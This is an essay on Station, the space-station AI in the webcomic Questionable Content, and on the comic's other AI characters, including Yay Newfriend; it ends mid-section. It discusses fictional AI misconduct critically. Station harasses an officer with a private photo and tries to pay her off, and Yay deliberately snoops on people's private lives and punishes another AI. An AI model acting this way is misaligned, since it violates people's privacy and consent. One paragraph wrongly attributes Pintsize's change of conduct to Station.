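# Station, the space-station AI in Jeph Jacques's Questionable Content

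## The comic and its world of sentient machines

Station is a sentient AI in *Questionable Content*, a webcomic that Jeph Jacques has written and drawn since 2003. It runs the space station where Hannelore Ellicott-Chatham, one of the main characters, grew up. It appears to people there as a hologram.

Most of *Questionable Content* takes place on Earth, far below Station. It follows a growing circle of friends, at first all in Northampton, Massachusetts, who serve coffee, shelve library books, play in a bad band, fall in love and break up. Several of them are machines. Jacques (2003) describes the comic's subject on its home page as "friendship, romance, and robots", and for the first several years the comic emphasized them in roughly that order.

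*Questionable Content* is usually called slice of life, meaning fiction about everyday events and relationships with little overarching plot. ComicsAlliance's *'Questionable Content' Moves Beyond Relationship Angst and into Science Fiction* compares the comic to a soap opera, which comes on five nights a week and gives its audience a short time with familiar people. A friend of the critic read several months of strips and said that remarkably little had happened. The AIs' stories move at the same pace. They have small talk, running jokes and money worries like everyone else, and a very capable machine can spend weeks of strips on a social embarrassment.

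### From indie rock to science fiction

In 2003 Jacques was answering telephones at a newspaper in Easthampton, Massachusetts, and reading webcomics between calls. He spent a month to six weeks on story and characters, as he recalled in The Daily Illini's *Romance, Robots and Indie Rock* (2011), and put the first four strips online together on August 1. He first planned a comic about "this kind of depressed guy and his robot". The guy is Marten Reed, an indie-rock fan with a dead-end job, and the robot is Pintsize, a small and filthy-minded machine who lives with him. The addition of Faye Whitaker, who becomes Marten's roommate, then shifted the story toward the humans. Pintsize was still part of the premise, and Skiffy and Fanty's *My ship is full of Questionable Content* points out that Marten comes home and talks to him about his day in the very first strip.

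The comic ran twice a week at first, then three times, and every weekday from September 2004. Strips typically have four to six panels. The comic reached 5,000 strips in March 2023 and had 5,909 by September 2026. Jacques said in York Vision's *20 Questions with Jeph Jacques* that he has plot points in mind far ahead but writes the daily strips as he goes. A loose idea such as "Marten and Hannelore go to space" can shape the next few weeks or months of strips.

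The music jokes faded first, a change Jacques described as mostly organic in Cook's *Jeph Jacques Talks Mental Health, Sexuality, and Trans Characters in Questionable Content*, an interview from December 2014, though he did at some point decide to stop making them. He called the characters' relationships the core of the comic. The turning point was a storyline around strip 500 in which Faye tells Marten that she saw her father kill himself. Jacques had meant to end the comic there, with Marten and Faye as a couple. He explained in Witt's *Jeph Jacques*, an interview for the Yale Record, that he kept postponing the ending because he liked making a living at something he "didn't suck at", and that he finally had the two talk and not get together.

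*Questionable Content's 17-year Journey From Edgy Shocks to Queer Comfort Food* (Women Write About Comics, 2020) describes that storyline as clunky and the 500 strips before it as hard going, but says the comic began to improve with it. Over the following years, a rotating ensemble replaced Marten as the lead, and AIs later joined it.

Science fiction was the last element of the comic to become prominent. Baldino, in *Jeph Jacques' Questionable Content*, asked Jacques at a 2012 convention when the science fiction had stopped being a background gag. Jacques answered that it had always been there, but that for about two years he had been thinking harder about how the technology would affect the world and "what role the robots and AIs have in society". He also said that whatever he adds needs a full explanation behind it, "if not in the comic at least in my head". He therefore leaves much of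 the setting unexplained in the comic, and readers have had to piece it together from asides.

By 2020 two AIs, the former police officer Roko Basilisk and the former combat robot Bubbles, were among the central characters. The critic at Women Write About Comics welcomed them but complained that Jacques likes exploring his setting through androids so much that his human characters of colour often end up in supporting roles.

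### A stranger world than it looks

The comic's Northampton has the same bands as the real one and nearly the same college (Smith becomes "Smif"), but talking machines are part of everyday life there. In a 2005 note on the comic's site, Jacques wrote that this world is "considerably stranger than our own". He thought the little talking robots running around everywhere should make that obvious, and was surprised at how often people took it for granted.

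The oversight is easy to understand. The AIs stay in the comic long enough for readers to get used to them, but most of its other advanced technology appears for only a strip or two. Examples include a Vespa scooter that transforms into a battle droid and a defence satellite that can hold a conversation.

The typical machine of the early years is the AnthroPC, a small sentient computer with a body that usually lives with a human companion. The Skiffy and Fanty reviewer describes it as something between a phone, a best friend and a "pet that's much smarter than you". Pintsize began with a boxy casing like a Windows PC of about 2001. Winslow, who lives with Hannelore, started out as an oversized iPod with limbs. Momo, companion to the reclusive gamer Marigold Farmer, started out as a pink-haired anime doll. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Jacques, Jeph* also lists more or less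 stylised robots and closely humanoid androids, most of them in pastel colours outside the range of human skin. Station fits none of these types because it is an AI that runs an entire habitat.

Sources differ slightly on when the comic is set. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the setting as an alternate version of the present. ComicsAlliance's *Your Job's A Joke, You're Broke*, a short guide for new readers, places it "a few minutes into the future", and Fanlore's fan-written page *Questionable Content* allows for either.

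Two critics set the comic after the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence and changes society. In the longer ComicsAlliance article, the critic recalls getting a funny look from a friend for bringing up the comic in a conversation about science fiction webcomics, and answering that "Questionable Content takes place after the Singularity". *Jeph Jacques' Questionable Content*, in Green Man Review, likewise describes a universe very much like ours, except that there "the AI Singularity has already taken place".

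Neither critic cites a strip in which anyone describes the event, so the label is an inference from the setting. It seems fair for the machines, since they are sentient, some are much cleverer than the people they live with, and nobody finds this unusual. The second half of the definition fits less well, because coffee shops still need staff, libraries still take interns, and people still get stuck in jobs they dislike. Fanlore similarly says that someone has solved the problem of AI and that this "seems not to have made a huge difference to society", although it also mentions hints of major changes in the wider world.

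That may reflect carelessness or the needs of a comic about a coffee shop, but Jacques's account of his models suggests that he also likes it this way. He told Baldino that the biggest influence on how he writes AI is probably Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, a far-future series in which, by his reckoning, half the characters are AIs and Banks treats this as ordinary. Jacques described them as "actual characters and not just weird bells-and-whistles". He also mentioned Isaac Asimov's robot books and William Gibson's novel *Idoru*, but put Banks well ahead of both. In the Culture novels, the most powerful AIs run starships and space habitats, and many of them are good company. They are obvious forerunners of Station, although Jacques did not make that connection in the interview.

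Jacques does not present the comic's world as a forecast. When the Yale Record's interviewer suggested that he had written what he knew, except with robots, he replied, "I wrote the world I prefer to live in." The interviewer then quoted his older remark that he was too pessimistic about the future of the species "to get my hopes up about real-world AI". Jacques said, as Witt records, that he goes back and forth. Most of his reasons for pessimism concerned people, who face climate change and dwindling resources, are short-sighted and never agree. He also said that the concept of intelligence raises so many odd philosophical issues that recreating it seemed "very alien" to him. But he added that nobody would have predicted cell phones thirty years earlier.

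### Persons, companions and property

The academic Rebecca Gibson discusses the comic in *Desire in the Age of Robots and AI* (2020), a book about robotic companionship as people imagine it and as engineers can build it. She praises Jacques for handling the differences between robots and humans in ways that "minimalize conflict, maximize attempts at understanding, and address people as people". The AIs have "choice and autonomy and sentience". They can choose companionship and sex, and those who work do so to keep their independence or to earn money for themselves. They can also be as unpleasant as any human, as Pintsize often is, groping people and hoarding pornography.

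Gibson thinks humans mostly treat the comic's AIs well, but that AIs are not treated "as complete equals". Part of her evidence is economic, as storylines center on AIs that can't afford the bodies they want.

The careers of individual AIs support the favourable half of this. Roko served as a police officer until she resigned over what the job stood for. Bubbles runs a robot repair shop with her romantic partner, Faye. May, who served a prison sentence, works as a convenience store clerk. Her case may be the most telling, because a court that convicts a machine has to regard it as capable of guilt.

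Other parts of the comic suggest that machines do not yet have full rights. Bubbles, a veteran with missing memories and little sense of who she is, enters the comic as a bouncer for an underground robot-fighting league. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction lists robot slavery among the deeper issues that Jacques occasionally explores, and the Green Man Review describes the civil rights of AIs as a major sub-theme. Northampton has a non-profit that fights on behalf of underprivileged AIs and robots, where Roko finds work after leaving the police. Questionable Content Wiki's *AI rights nonprofit* says the organisation pays so little that everyone there has a second job; the supervisor, Beepatrice, does quality control for a maker of sex toys.

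The AnthroPC at home is the awkward case. When Momo began to want a human-sized chassis (the comic's word for an AI's body), partly because it would make her eligible for work, the ComicsAlliance critic saw Jacques confronting a "strange dichotomy" between robots as autonomous persons and robots as property. The critic respected the attempt but was not completely convinced by the reasons for sentient machines to live as household companions at all. Two or three years later, Jacques told Cook, while explaining what holds his cast together, that the robots' "literal purpose" is to help out "their people". This does not remove the doubt, because someone built to serve a particular person has a narrower freedom than Gibson describes, even if the service is affectionate and, as Jacques added, comes with a lot of sarcasm.

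The two may disagree partly because they wrote years apart. The ComicsAlliance critic was writing just as Jacques started to take the question seriously, while Gibson could draw on years of further strips, with many more AIs who hold jobs and live independently. Later events tend to support Gibson's view. Marten has since moved to Cubetown, a fictional research institute off the coast of Nova Scotia, and Pintsize is no longer his companion. Their separation looks more like two housemates parting than an owner disposing of a computer.

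Gibson also includes Station, as "a station-controlling AI presence", at the end of her list of the people who make the cast diverse. Others on the list are a trans woman, a man with a bionic hand, and a spider robot. She doesn't put Station in a separate category for being large or powerful. The entry just before it is Hannelore, a woman who has obsessive-compulsive disorder.

### Hannelore

Hannelore joins the comic in strip 515, as a stranger who seems to be stalking Marten and turns out to live upstairs. She has severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and hardly sleeps. She later takes a job at Coffee of Doom, the café where Faye works. Jacques has said more than once that he puts his own neuroses into her. When an interviewer for the Yale Record asked which comic-strip character he would most like to have lunch with, he said he would have to meet Hannelore and tell her, "Sorry I messed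 you up so bad."

Her childhood partly explains this. Both her parents are billionaires. Her mother paid her little attention, and her father, an inventor, raised her on the space station. The Green Man Review critic describes both parents as brilliant, but one as neglectful and the other as emotionally abusive. In one storyline set in Northampton, a man stalks her because he adores her father, who invented the man's prosthetic hand.

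For years the space station was just a detail of Hannelore's background that helped explain her oddness, and the ComicsAlliance critic considered it secondary to the romance and the snarky talk over coffee. Jacques mostly keeps such places offstage, except in a long story in which Marten and Marigold travel up with Hannelore to see where she grew up, and meet Station.

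## The visit to the space station and Station's apology

The story of the visit had begun by strip 2147. TV Tropes, a fan-edited catalogue of storytelling devices, cites strips 2147 and 2152 from the story but gives no dates. The comic's schedule of five strips a week allows an estimate. Counting forward from strip 416 (August 2005) puts strip 2147 no earlier than about March 20, 2012, and counting back from strip 5000 (March 2023) puts it no later than the first days of April 2012. The six printed collections listed in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction end at strip 1799, so none of them includes the story.

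Much of the comedy comes from other people's assumptions about sex. In strip 2147 Hannelore's father, John Ellicott, decides that Marten must be the friend who taught his daughter that physical contact can be good, and assumes that the contact was sexual. Five strips later someone assumes that the visitors came up to have sex in zero gravity, and there is a lot of talk about being just friends. Marigold, by contrast, fails to notice that a scientist named Francis is flirting with her, and Hannelore has to tell her in capital letters.

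Ellicott is a harmless mad scientist, and TV Tropes credits him with inventing the comic's AI technology. When Marten joked that robot sex was probably how AI came about, Hannelore said she had once asked her father about it, and he panicked and avoided the question. Station therefore runs the home of the man who made AIs like it possible, and he may well have built Station himself.

### What Station can do

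The people aboard the space station live inside Station, an AI with opinions and a sense of humour. Station runs the place, so it presumably controls the air and heating as well as the doors, although no critic describes a scene that depends on any of these.

Station can also project images into the air around them, including its own hologram. The ComicsAlliance critic ends by hoping for "a few more holographic animals orbiting around his characters' heads", so at least one person on the trip evidently had some. Station most likely projected them, though the critic does not say who did. TV Tropes also lists the station computer under "Sophisticated as Hell", its label for characters who mix elevated language with slang or swearing.

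Station also has, or can get, an embarrassing photo of a military officer, and it can use the photo to humiliate her. ComicsAlliance's summary of the scene doesn't establish where the photo came from. Station may have taken it with cameras aboard, which would mean that an AI that may turn what it sees into a joke is watching everyone who lives there. Or it may have found the photo on an old public page, as a colleague with a search engine could have done. It is therefore safer to say that Station had access to something the officer would have liked to keep private than to say that it watches everyone.

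Station can offer an individual millions of dollars in corporate shares to smooth over a prank, apparently on its own initiative. It is unclear whether Station owns the shares or merely manages part of the Ellicott-Chatham fortune, but either way it has access to far more money than the comic's poorer AIs. When May needs a replacement body, for example, Marigold plans to help by selling what may be the only surviving copy of a notorious pornographic anime, which turns out to be worth about eighty dollars.

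Station's intelligence is the hardest of its powers to judge. Momo explains in the comic that nearly all her processing power goes into keeping her sentient, and that she experiences time much as humans do. According to TV Tropes, the big AIs might think faster, but their minds are too alien to describe in human terms, and thinking at a human level is "just a subroutine to them", a small part of a much larger program. TV Tropes also places the Singularity just before strip 1777, less than a year and a half before the visit. A lot of supercomputers apparently became much cleverer then, but this had little effect on anyone because they still liked humans.

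Station looks like one of these big AIs. However, that description is a fan summary of scattered remarks, and Station doesn't seem at all alien during the visit. It shows off and makes a joke at someone's expense. It is also not the most powerful machine in the comic. TV Tropes' *Questionable Content Other Characters* records that a later character, Yay Newfriend, mentions offhand being more powerful than Station.

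### The photo, the shares and the officer's reply

The episode with the officer begins as a prank. Station humiliates her with the photo, realizes it has gone too far, and tries to apologize by offering her the shares. Jacques originally meant to end the episode there.

That looked like an ending because the gift is absurdly out of proportion to the offence. The joke is that a computer with enormous resources handles a social blunder the way a corporation settles a lawsuit. The officer has a bad day and becomes a millionaire. A reader who does not think about the photo could even feel that the officer benefited overall.

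ComicsAlliance reports that Jacques was uncomfortable with the way he had left things and decided to have the officer explain to Station that what it did was sexual harassment. She also returns the money. The critic was writing while the space station story was still running, so Jacques must have changed his mind within weeks at most. Because he writes his strips from day to day, he could have a character respond to a joke that he could no longer withdraw.

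The officer's reply changes how the offer looks as well as how the story ends. In the first version, the shares are the apology, and they work because nobody objects. After her reply, the same shares look more like an attempt to buy her off, even if Station meant them kindly. Returning them matters as much as what she tells Station. If she had explained about harassment but kept the millions, Station could reasonably have concluded that it was allowed to harass people as long as it paid them.

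### Knowing a great deal and misjudging it

Station apologized, so it must have known that it had upset the officer, but it seems to have misjudged the kind of harm it had done. It treated the photo as an embarrassment, which a large enough present might outweigh. Harassment is a wrong done to a particular person, who is entitled to have it acknowledged and may not want anything from whoever did it.

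More intelligence of the sort TV Tropes describes might not have helped. If human-level thought is a minor routine for Station, it already had plenty of capacity to work out how the officer would feel, but it didn't know her view until she told it. It could perhaps have asked her before sending the money. A clever and generous agent may skip that step because it can guess at an answer and pay for it immediately.

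Station's wealth also made the mistake easier. Someone without money who has humiliated a colleague can offer little except an admission, but Station could go straight to compensation. It may have picked up the habit from Ellicott, who once responded to his daughter being single by sending her a robot boyfriend. That connection is speculative, but in both cases someone with vast technical means tries to solve an emotional problem by sending something.

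The officer is in an awkward position that the comic's earlier jokes about badly behaved machines had avoided. Pintsize constantly harasses people, but his victims usually retaliate by taking him apart or stuffing him with birdseed. Nobody can do that to Station. If the officer was aboard at the time, as the setting suggests, she was rebuking the system that ran the rooms around her. No commander or court takes her side in the ComicsAlliance summary, although May went to prison for her crimes in the same world. The officer relies entirely on Station's willingness to listen. Fortunately for her, this works because Station is well disposed and had already tried to make amends, but its goodwill is not much of a safeguard for anyone else.

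This reading should not be pushed too far, because Jacques did not set out to write about the moral blind spots of powerful machines. He wrote a gag, disliked what it implied and repaired it. The discomfort that ComicsAlliance reports was about how he had treated the officer's humiliation. The scene would also work almost unchanged with a human billionaire in Station's place. Rich men have long embarrassed women and then offered them money, and a reader could fairly take the episode as a comment on them.

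I think the second objection is the more serious, though it also gives some support to the other side. The scene works equally well with a human offender, which is consistent with how Jacques treats AIs everywhere else in the comic, as people with ordinary failings. The officer explains to Station what it did, as she would to a colleague who should have known better, rather than telling it that it has malfunctioned or asking Ellicott to adjust it. Her explanation assumes that Station can understand a moral reason and that it is to blame.

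The ComicsAlliance critic does not describe Station's answer or any later change in its conduct, so it is unclear whether the lesson lasted. The revision did suit the comic's direction. Years later, even Pintsize, who had bought a human-sized body, realized that his friends would no longer accept his old pranks.

### How readers took the story

The ComicsAlliance critic called the whole trip "easily my favorite thing ever to happen in QC" while admitting to a bias toward science fiction. The critic enjoyed it partly because Jacques's usual jokes seemed funnier with a sentient space station around. The critic also argued that Jacques's drawing had improved radically over a few years, but that until recently his writing had not kept pace. In the critic's view, he had settled into a comfortable rhythm of break-ups, reconciliations and therapy, and the critic had expected him to continue that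 way indefinitely.

The officer's reply was one of the main pieces of evidence that he had not. The critic took it as a sign that Jacques, who had always considered why his characters were flawed, had become a more thoughtful writer and was now considering the world they lived in too. The critic seems right about Jacques's care but a little generous about his world-building. Jacques caught a problem in his own joke and fixed it in public, which many cartoonists would not have bothered to do. But the fix depended on taking a minor human character seriously, which he had been doing since long before the comic's characters went to space.

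One webcomic blogger, who loved the comic and considered it, at its best, one of the three best they read, groaned when a later storyline took much of the cast to the very large house of a library intern's parents. The blogger feared that, like the space station story, it would dwell on its setting and on new characters whom readers would barely see again.

This is a reasonable complaint about pacing. Readers came for a group of friends in Northampton, and the trip left most of those friends on the ground for weeks while the strips followed strangers like Francis and the officer. The complaint is less fair to Station, because Jacques brought it back after the visitors went home and eventually gave it a partner.

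## Station's relationships and the question of a body

Station's partner is Tilly, a nonbinary human who works as an assistant to the Ellicott-Chatham family. TV Tropes listed the two as a couple by May 2024 but gives no strip number for the start of the relationship. Station's other known ties, to Hannelore and her father, probably go back much further.

### Hannelore and her father

Hannelore grew up aboard the space station, so Station has probably known her longer than any of her friends in Northampton have. That would make it old for an AI. Most of the comic's AIs are young by human standards. Momo is about three, according to TV Tropes, although she has the mind of a young adult. Hannelore is in her twenties, so if Station was already talking to her when she was small, it has been sentient several times as long as Momo. But it could also have started as an ordinary control system and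 become sentient later.

A hologram would have been easy company for a child like Hannelore, because it carries no germs and can't brush against anyone. But a friend had to teach her that physical contact can be good, which implies that nobody at home had. Station could have kept her company for years, but it couldn't have taught her this without a body.

On Earth, Hannelore lives with Winslow, a much smaller AI whom ComicsAlliance describes as cautious enough to be a perfect target for Pintsize. TV Tropes lists "What if alligators" as a worry he shares with Hannelore. Station is a very different friend, one that embarrassed a military officer for a joke.

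Station's relationship with John Ellicott is harder to describe, because it runs his home and he may also have created it. According to TV Tropes, he "might have" had sex with a computer, but nothing in the entry suggests that the computer was Station.

His dealings with his daughter, Hannelore, are better documented, and many consist of sending her machines. He once sent a device without explaining it, and Hannelore, Marten and the librarian Claire spent a whole strip guessing its purpose. Their theories included disinfection and aiming an orbital bombardment. Then Dora, who owns the café, walked in and asked why they didn't just call him. The space station can apparently be reached by phone, so Hannelore could presumably talk to Station without leaving Northampton.

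### The hologram

The hologram gives people aboard the space station someone to look at while they talk to Station. The ComicsAlliance critic calls Station "he", which may reflect how the hologram looks or may just be the critic's habit. Nearly all the comic's AIs speak in rectangular balloons and its humans in rounded ones, so readers can recognise a machine's voice even when the speaker isn't drawn.

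May, the AI who went to prison, once had to get by with something similar. For a while Dale, a gamer who later took a job at the café, could see and talk to her through his augmented-reality glasses. She appeared as an anime maid, a form meant to appeal to his tastes, and she was bitter about it. Station is better off because it presumably controls its own projectors and chooses its own appearance.

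After her release, May had a solid but shoddy body. Her arm fell off, and then she tripped over one of Dale's swords, lost half the artificial muscle in her face, and had to go out in public with a paper bag over her head. None of this can happen to a hologram, but a hologram also can't pick things up or hold on to people as May can.

### Tilly

That limitation matters most with Tilly. TV Tropes comments that "what form that relationship might take is anyone's guess".

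The question of Station's body is reasonable because the comic's other human-AI couples are very physical. Faye used to bang her head on Bubbles's armour whenever she hugged her, a running joke that ended when Bubbles took the armour off. When Hannelore came home from a long trip and found them together, she stood smiling at them until Bubbles hugged Faye and kissed the top of her head. May and the songwriter Sven have an adventurous sex life despite the state of May's body.

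Tilly can't hug a hologram, but a couple can still talk, which is what people do in most of *Questionable Content*. Relationships in the comic also don't have to fit a known type. Melon, a scatterbrained robot, lives with another robot called Arthur. They sometimes play house like a human couple and otherwise behave more like playmates. According to TV Tropes, human terms may not be able to define their relationship. The comic has also made fun of people who theorise about such relationships, through a student writing a thesis on the post-Singularity who lectures Bubbles about relations between humans and AIs and brushes off her obvious resentment.

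A more practical difficulty is that Station runs the space station. If Tilly lives aboard, they live inside their partner and would need a spaceplane to leave after a quarrel, whereas Faye can walk out of the repair shop after a quarrel with Bubbles. The officer who complained about the photo had to rely on Station's willingness to listen, and someone who lived with Station would rely on it every day. TV Tropes mentions no such trouble between Station and Tilly.

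Station's job may help explain why it would want a partner. Melon's sister Lemon is a therapist for AIs, and most of her clients run nuclear power stations and other advanced scientific installations, where they tend to get lonely and depressed. Station does comparable work, though it has people living aboard, and none of the accounts describes it as unhappy.

### Getting drunk without a drink

AIs in the comic can get drunk using software that simulates the effects of alcohol. Millefeuille, a researcher at an optics company, has the "Pro" version. During a night in with other robots, she reached eight on a ten-point scale of drunkenness while the rest were below four. She can switch the program off at any time, but once drunk she usually lacks the judgement to want to. Melon once caught fire during a night of heavy simulated drinking and needed repairs. Some robots evidently drink real alcohol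 too, since Millefeuille's apparent tears once turned out to be ouzo from the night before.

Station could run such a program without a mouth or a stomach. Station also looks after the air supply, so a drunk Station would be more alarming than Millefeuille, which would probably make the scene funny. TV Tropes describes Millefeuille's and Melon's evenings in some detail but has no such scene for Station, so it is safer to treat Station's drunkenness as something the comic's rules allow than as an episode with known details.

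### What a new chassis changes

Many of the comic's other AIs have changed bodies, which usually affects how people treat them. Momo needed a human-sized chassis to be eligible for work, although her mind would be the same in either body. This suggests that somebody is judging her by her size, and that a small body marks her as a household device. An AI that can't work until it has a bigger body also can't earn the money to buy one, so it depends on the generosity of the human it lives with.

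A more mundane explanation may be that a robot the size of a doll can't reach the shelves. That wouldn't rule out office work, though, since AIs with desk jobs can plug straight into their workstations, according to TV Tropes, although some prefer to "work externally". The comic also seems to have relaxed or forgotten the rule. The review site Diverse Tech Geek mentions that Roko, the former police officer, later has a coworker with a body like Pintsize's old one.

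Station already runs an entire habitat without a chassis, so it would not need one to qualify for work. But ownership may be a more serious issue for Station than for Momo. Momo can leave her old body behind without affecting anyone else, while Station's nearest equivalent to a body is a building full of people, which probably belongs to the Ellicott-Chathams.

Pintsize's new chassis changed what he could get away with. While he was small, his groping and his friends' violent revenge both passed for slapstick. His new body is "human standard", the comic's polite term for "anatomically correct", which is considered insensitive there. A man-sized figure grabbing people is frightening, and Pintsize knew his friends would not put up with it.

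The change in Station came from more than fear of being caught. When he tries to make a crude remark about the breasts of Willow, a taqueria worker, what TV Tropes calls his "newfound sense of propriety" stops him halfway through every word. This causes him a minor crisis, but Willow is delighted, and she joins the fragments into a single word and adopts it. He hasn't reformed completely. In strip 4750 he is still arguing about one of his favourite sexual subjects, though he does no more than talk about it.

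Station's case gives reason to doubt that a humanlike body teaches an AI manners, as Pintsize's case might suggest. Station had no body when the officer told it that it had harassed her, and she held it to the same standard as anyone else. Pintsize's small casing had protected him from that standard because it made him seem cute, but people don't see a space station that way.

Some changes of body mean less. Winslow got an android body at a shop resembling an Apple Store. Diverse Tech Geek suggests that Jacques may have wanted a quiet way to update the character's dated iPod design.

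Roko had a much harder time. Crushbot, a huge, clumsy robot, accidentally flattened her original body. Her mind survived, and she woke in a virtual environment where Lemon advised her. She then moved into a new body but could not feel at home in it, a condition that The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction calls "Identity dysphoria". In one dream, the ghosts of her old and new bodies kissed. Lemon helped her through an episode of dissociation with guided meditation and a vial of strong-smelling goo from a dumpster.

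Some of the strangeness Roko felt in her new body was her own doing, because she had never learned what her old one could do. She was amused to read in the manual that the new body could change the colour of its skin, until Yay Newfriend told her that the old one could too. She still grieved for the old body, so an AI in this comic can't always change bodies easily. Moving from one android body to another caused Roko a lasting crisis, and Station would face a far greater change in moving from an orbital habitat to a body with legs.

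### Whether Station has moved to Earth

Leda comes closest to having done it. She used to inhabit a submarine armed with nuclear missiles but was transferred to a standard civilian chassis, and she now works alongside other AIs at a business called Idoru. Nobody deleted the launch codes from her memory, and her eyes turn red when she mentions this.

A mind that once ran a large and dangerous machine can live among people in the comic's Northampton. Station's household would have had the money to arrange this for Station, and Ellicott evidently had access to humanlike bodies years before they became common. When he sent Hannelore her robot boyfriend, Faye objected that "you don't see fully humanoid robots running around everywhere".

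No strip that TV Tropes cites puts Station in a humanlike chassis or has it living on Earth. The site's entry on Tilly, in the May 2024 version that covers the comic through strip 5152, still describes Station as having a "holographic avatar". A later page on minor characters mentions Station only in passing, to show how powerful Yay is. Jacques has drawn more than 700 strips since strip 5152, and fan editors write up what interests them, so Station could have gained a body or moved to Earth without either page mentioning it. The evidence suggests that Station stayed in orbit and appeared to its partner as a hologram until at least late 2023. It doesn't show why Station would want a body, though the relationship with Tilly suggests an obvious reason.

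Station might not have to give anything up to have a body. Leda left her submarine and Roko lost her old body for good, but Yay lives in several identical bodies at once. If thinking at a human level really is a minor routine for the big AIs, Station might be able to walk around Northampton with Tilly while still running the space station.

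## A more powerful AI that wants friends: Yay Newfriend

Most characters believe an AI can be in only one place at a time. Bubbles explains in strip 3239 that a single AI's consciousness doesn't spread across a network of processors. About 800 strips later, Yay Newfriend calls this a misconception and says it works to their advantage. Yay is one mind in several identical bodies. They refer to themselves as "we", describe themselves as "gender noncommittal", and mention in passing they are more powerful than Station.

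Nobody knows where Yay came from, and Yay says only that people would rather not know. According to the Questionable Content Wiki, Bubbles compares the world of AIs to a coral reef and Yay to a giant squid. Yay's speech also looks different, because Yay first spoke in the rounded balloons used for humans. Jacques explained on Twitter that Yay has a more sophisticated voice system. Some of Yay's bodies have since spoken in rectangular balloons as well.

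### Bubbles's memories

Yay first appears in strip 3391, wearing a business suit, and offers to help Bubbles. Bubbles's boss at the illegal fighting ring, a robot named Corpse Witch, had a hold over her because Corpse Witch was supposedly keeping Bubbles's memories of her old military squadron in encrypted form. Yay offers to decrypt them and wants nothing in return.

Yay did little to earn anyone's trust. They introduced themselves only as "a sympathetic party" and said they were the reason dreaming androids wake "up screaming". Bubbles reasoned that an AI this powerful could hurt her without faking an offer of help, but Yay immediately replied that they might enjoy the pretence. Jacques called them "Spookybot" in his notes, and Faye used the name in the comic.

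The decryption took place inside Bubbles's mind, which Yay had turned into a virtual environment that a human could walk around in. They sent in Emily, who works at the café. As TV Tropes describes it, she found an impossibly tall room with doors sticking out of the walls, each of them a block of data. Her search engine appeared as a map and her decryption program as a huge key. Corpse Witch had left a defence that appeared as a giant monster, and Emily had a pop-gun to delete it. But the room that should have held the memories was empty, because Corpse Witch had deleted them and put kill-codes in their place.

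Yay comforted Bubbles, reminded her that she had friends, and went to find Corpse Witch. Yay had planned to keep Corpse Witch as a plaything, but Bubbles had already spared her, so Yay offered her a choice. She could turn herself in, confess and accept whatever sentence she got, or stay in Yay's "tender mercies" forever. Yay gave her a sample of the second option, which Jacques did not show.

Yay also shut down the fighting ring and replaced it with a legal one in a single strip. They gave the new ring to another robot, Jeremy, and helped Roko, who was still a police officer, with her investigation. After listening in on a thank-you, they left the comic for about 400 strips, or more than a year and a half at five strips a week.

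### Roko and Aurelia

Yay came back in strip 3838, when Roko quit the police, and condescendingly wished her luck. They visited again after Crushbot flattened her and she moved into her new body. Roko found them cryptic and annoying, and for some time could not tell what they wanted.

Roko found out in a conversation that runs from strip 4035 to strip 4043. During it, Yay donated two billion dollars to charity and followed the recipients' reactions in real time. Yay did this easily, but had trouble admitting that they kept visiting Roko because she was fun to be around. Roko asked, "You've never made a friend, have you?"

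Melon arrived during the same visit and greeted the stranger with "Yay! New friend!" Yay had never had a name, so they took the greeting as their name. They later rented a recharging pod in Roko's building to see more of her. TV Tropes suggests Yay may be in love with Roko, partly because they became very jealous when Faye kissed Roko's knee after repairing it.

Yay met Aurelia, a motherly woman, through her dog, Cosmo. Yay has two greyhounds, Azathoth and Mr. Smooches, and will tolerate a lot of company to meet someone else's pet. Yay was mortified when Marten guessed that the two had met through a dating site. TV Tropes also records that Cosmo once mistook Yay for a kidnapper and pulled down the back of their shorts.

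Yay reluctantly admitted their loneliness to Aurelia. Yay had gone almost completely off the grid to hide their abilities, and these few friendships were nearly all the company they had ever had. Yay is only two years old and blushes about it, insisting that an AI's age "doesn't map the same way". TV Tropes interprets the menace of their early appearances as overcompensation. The menace wears off, and when Yay tried their frightening face on Elliot, a bakery worker, he was amused because they had just spent twenty minutes playing with his cat.

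### One firm principle

Yay told Roko that they struggle with ethics, which can seem "a bit pointless when one is as powerful as we are". They said that if they stand for one thing, it is that "the sanctity of the mind must never be violated", even for benevolent reasons.

The first remark is less sinister than it sounds. People follow many everyday rules partly because breaking them has consequences, and hardly anyone can impose consequences on Yay. That leaves concern for others as a reason to behave, and Yay had only recently begun getting to know anyone. Questionable Content Wiki notes that Yay doesn't share the usual ideas about property or the value of money. It doesn't record whose two billion dollars they gave away.

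Roko's case shows that the principle constrains Yay. Roko could not feel at home in her new body, and Yay could apparently have cured this by altering her mind. Yay refused, even though they were fond of her and could see that she was unhappy.

Yay may distinguish between restoring a mind and rewriting it, which would explain why they made an apparent exception for Bubbles. They sent Emily into Bubbles's mind with the tools to edit it. Bubbles had agreed, and the purpose was to return something that Corpse Witch had taken from her, but Yay still found it "unnerving".

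Corpse Witch's punishment is harder to reconcile with the principle. She did not consent to the sample of punishment Yay gave her. If it was something done to her mind, Yay broke their own rule to punish someone else for breaking it, and would have kept breaking it indefinitely if she had refused to confess. Yay may have meant the principle to protect only victims at that stage. They had no friends yet who might have argued with them about it.

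### Listening to everyone

Yay's principle forbids them to tamper with people's minds, but it allows them to observe what people are doing. They sense activity, including wireless traffic, over an enormous range as naturally as people see and hear, and they can't switch this off. They hear Elliot pacing in his apartment, and they claim to have a "remote dog-sensing suite" that reports the breed and current activities of dogs in other buildings.

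None of this troubled Yay before they had friends. Then Roko began to scold them for snooping, and she had a point, because some of it is deliberate. Yay looks up people's entire online histories, a habit that probably began as a way of staying hidden. When Faye and Bubbles seemed to be having trouble as a couple, Yay listened in on purpose, apparently to make sure things ended well, and then shared dog pictures with Faye.

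Questionable Content Wiki credits Roko and Aurelia with teaching Yay to respect privacy, and cites strip 4035. Yay evidently didn't learn this very well, because in strip 4570 they are still announcing, based on seismometer readings, that nobody in the building is having sex. Yay can't be expected to stop hearing things, but they could keep quiet about what they hear and stop looking up the rest. People in apartments with thin walls do something similar, although their neighbours can hear them too, and nobody can listen in on Yay.

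### Lemon's patients

Lemon, the therapist to AIs that run power stations and scientific installations, has patients with a loneliness similar to Yay's. While helping Roko, Lemon mentioned that she was out of practice with typical AIs, so the big installations must take up nearly all her time.

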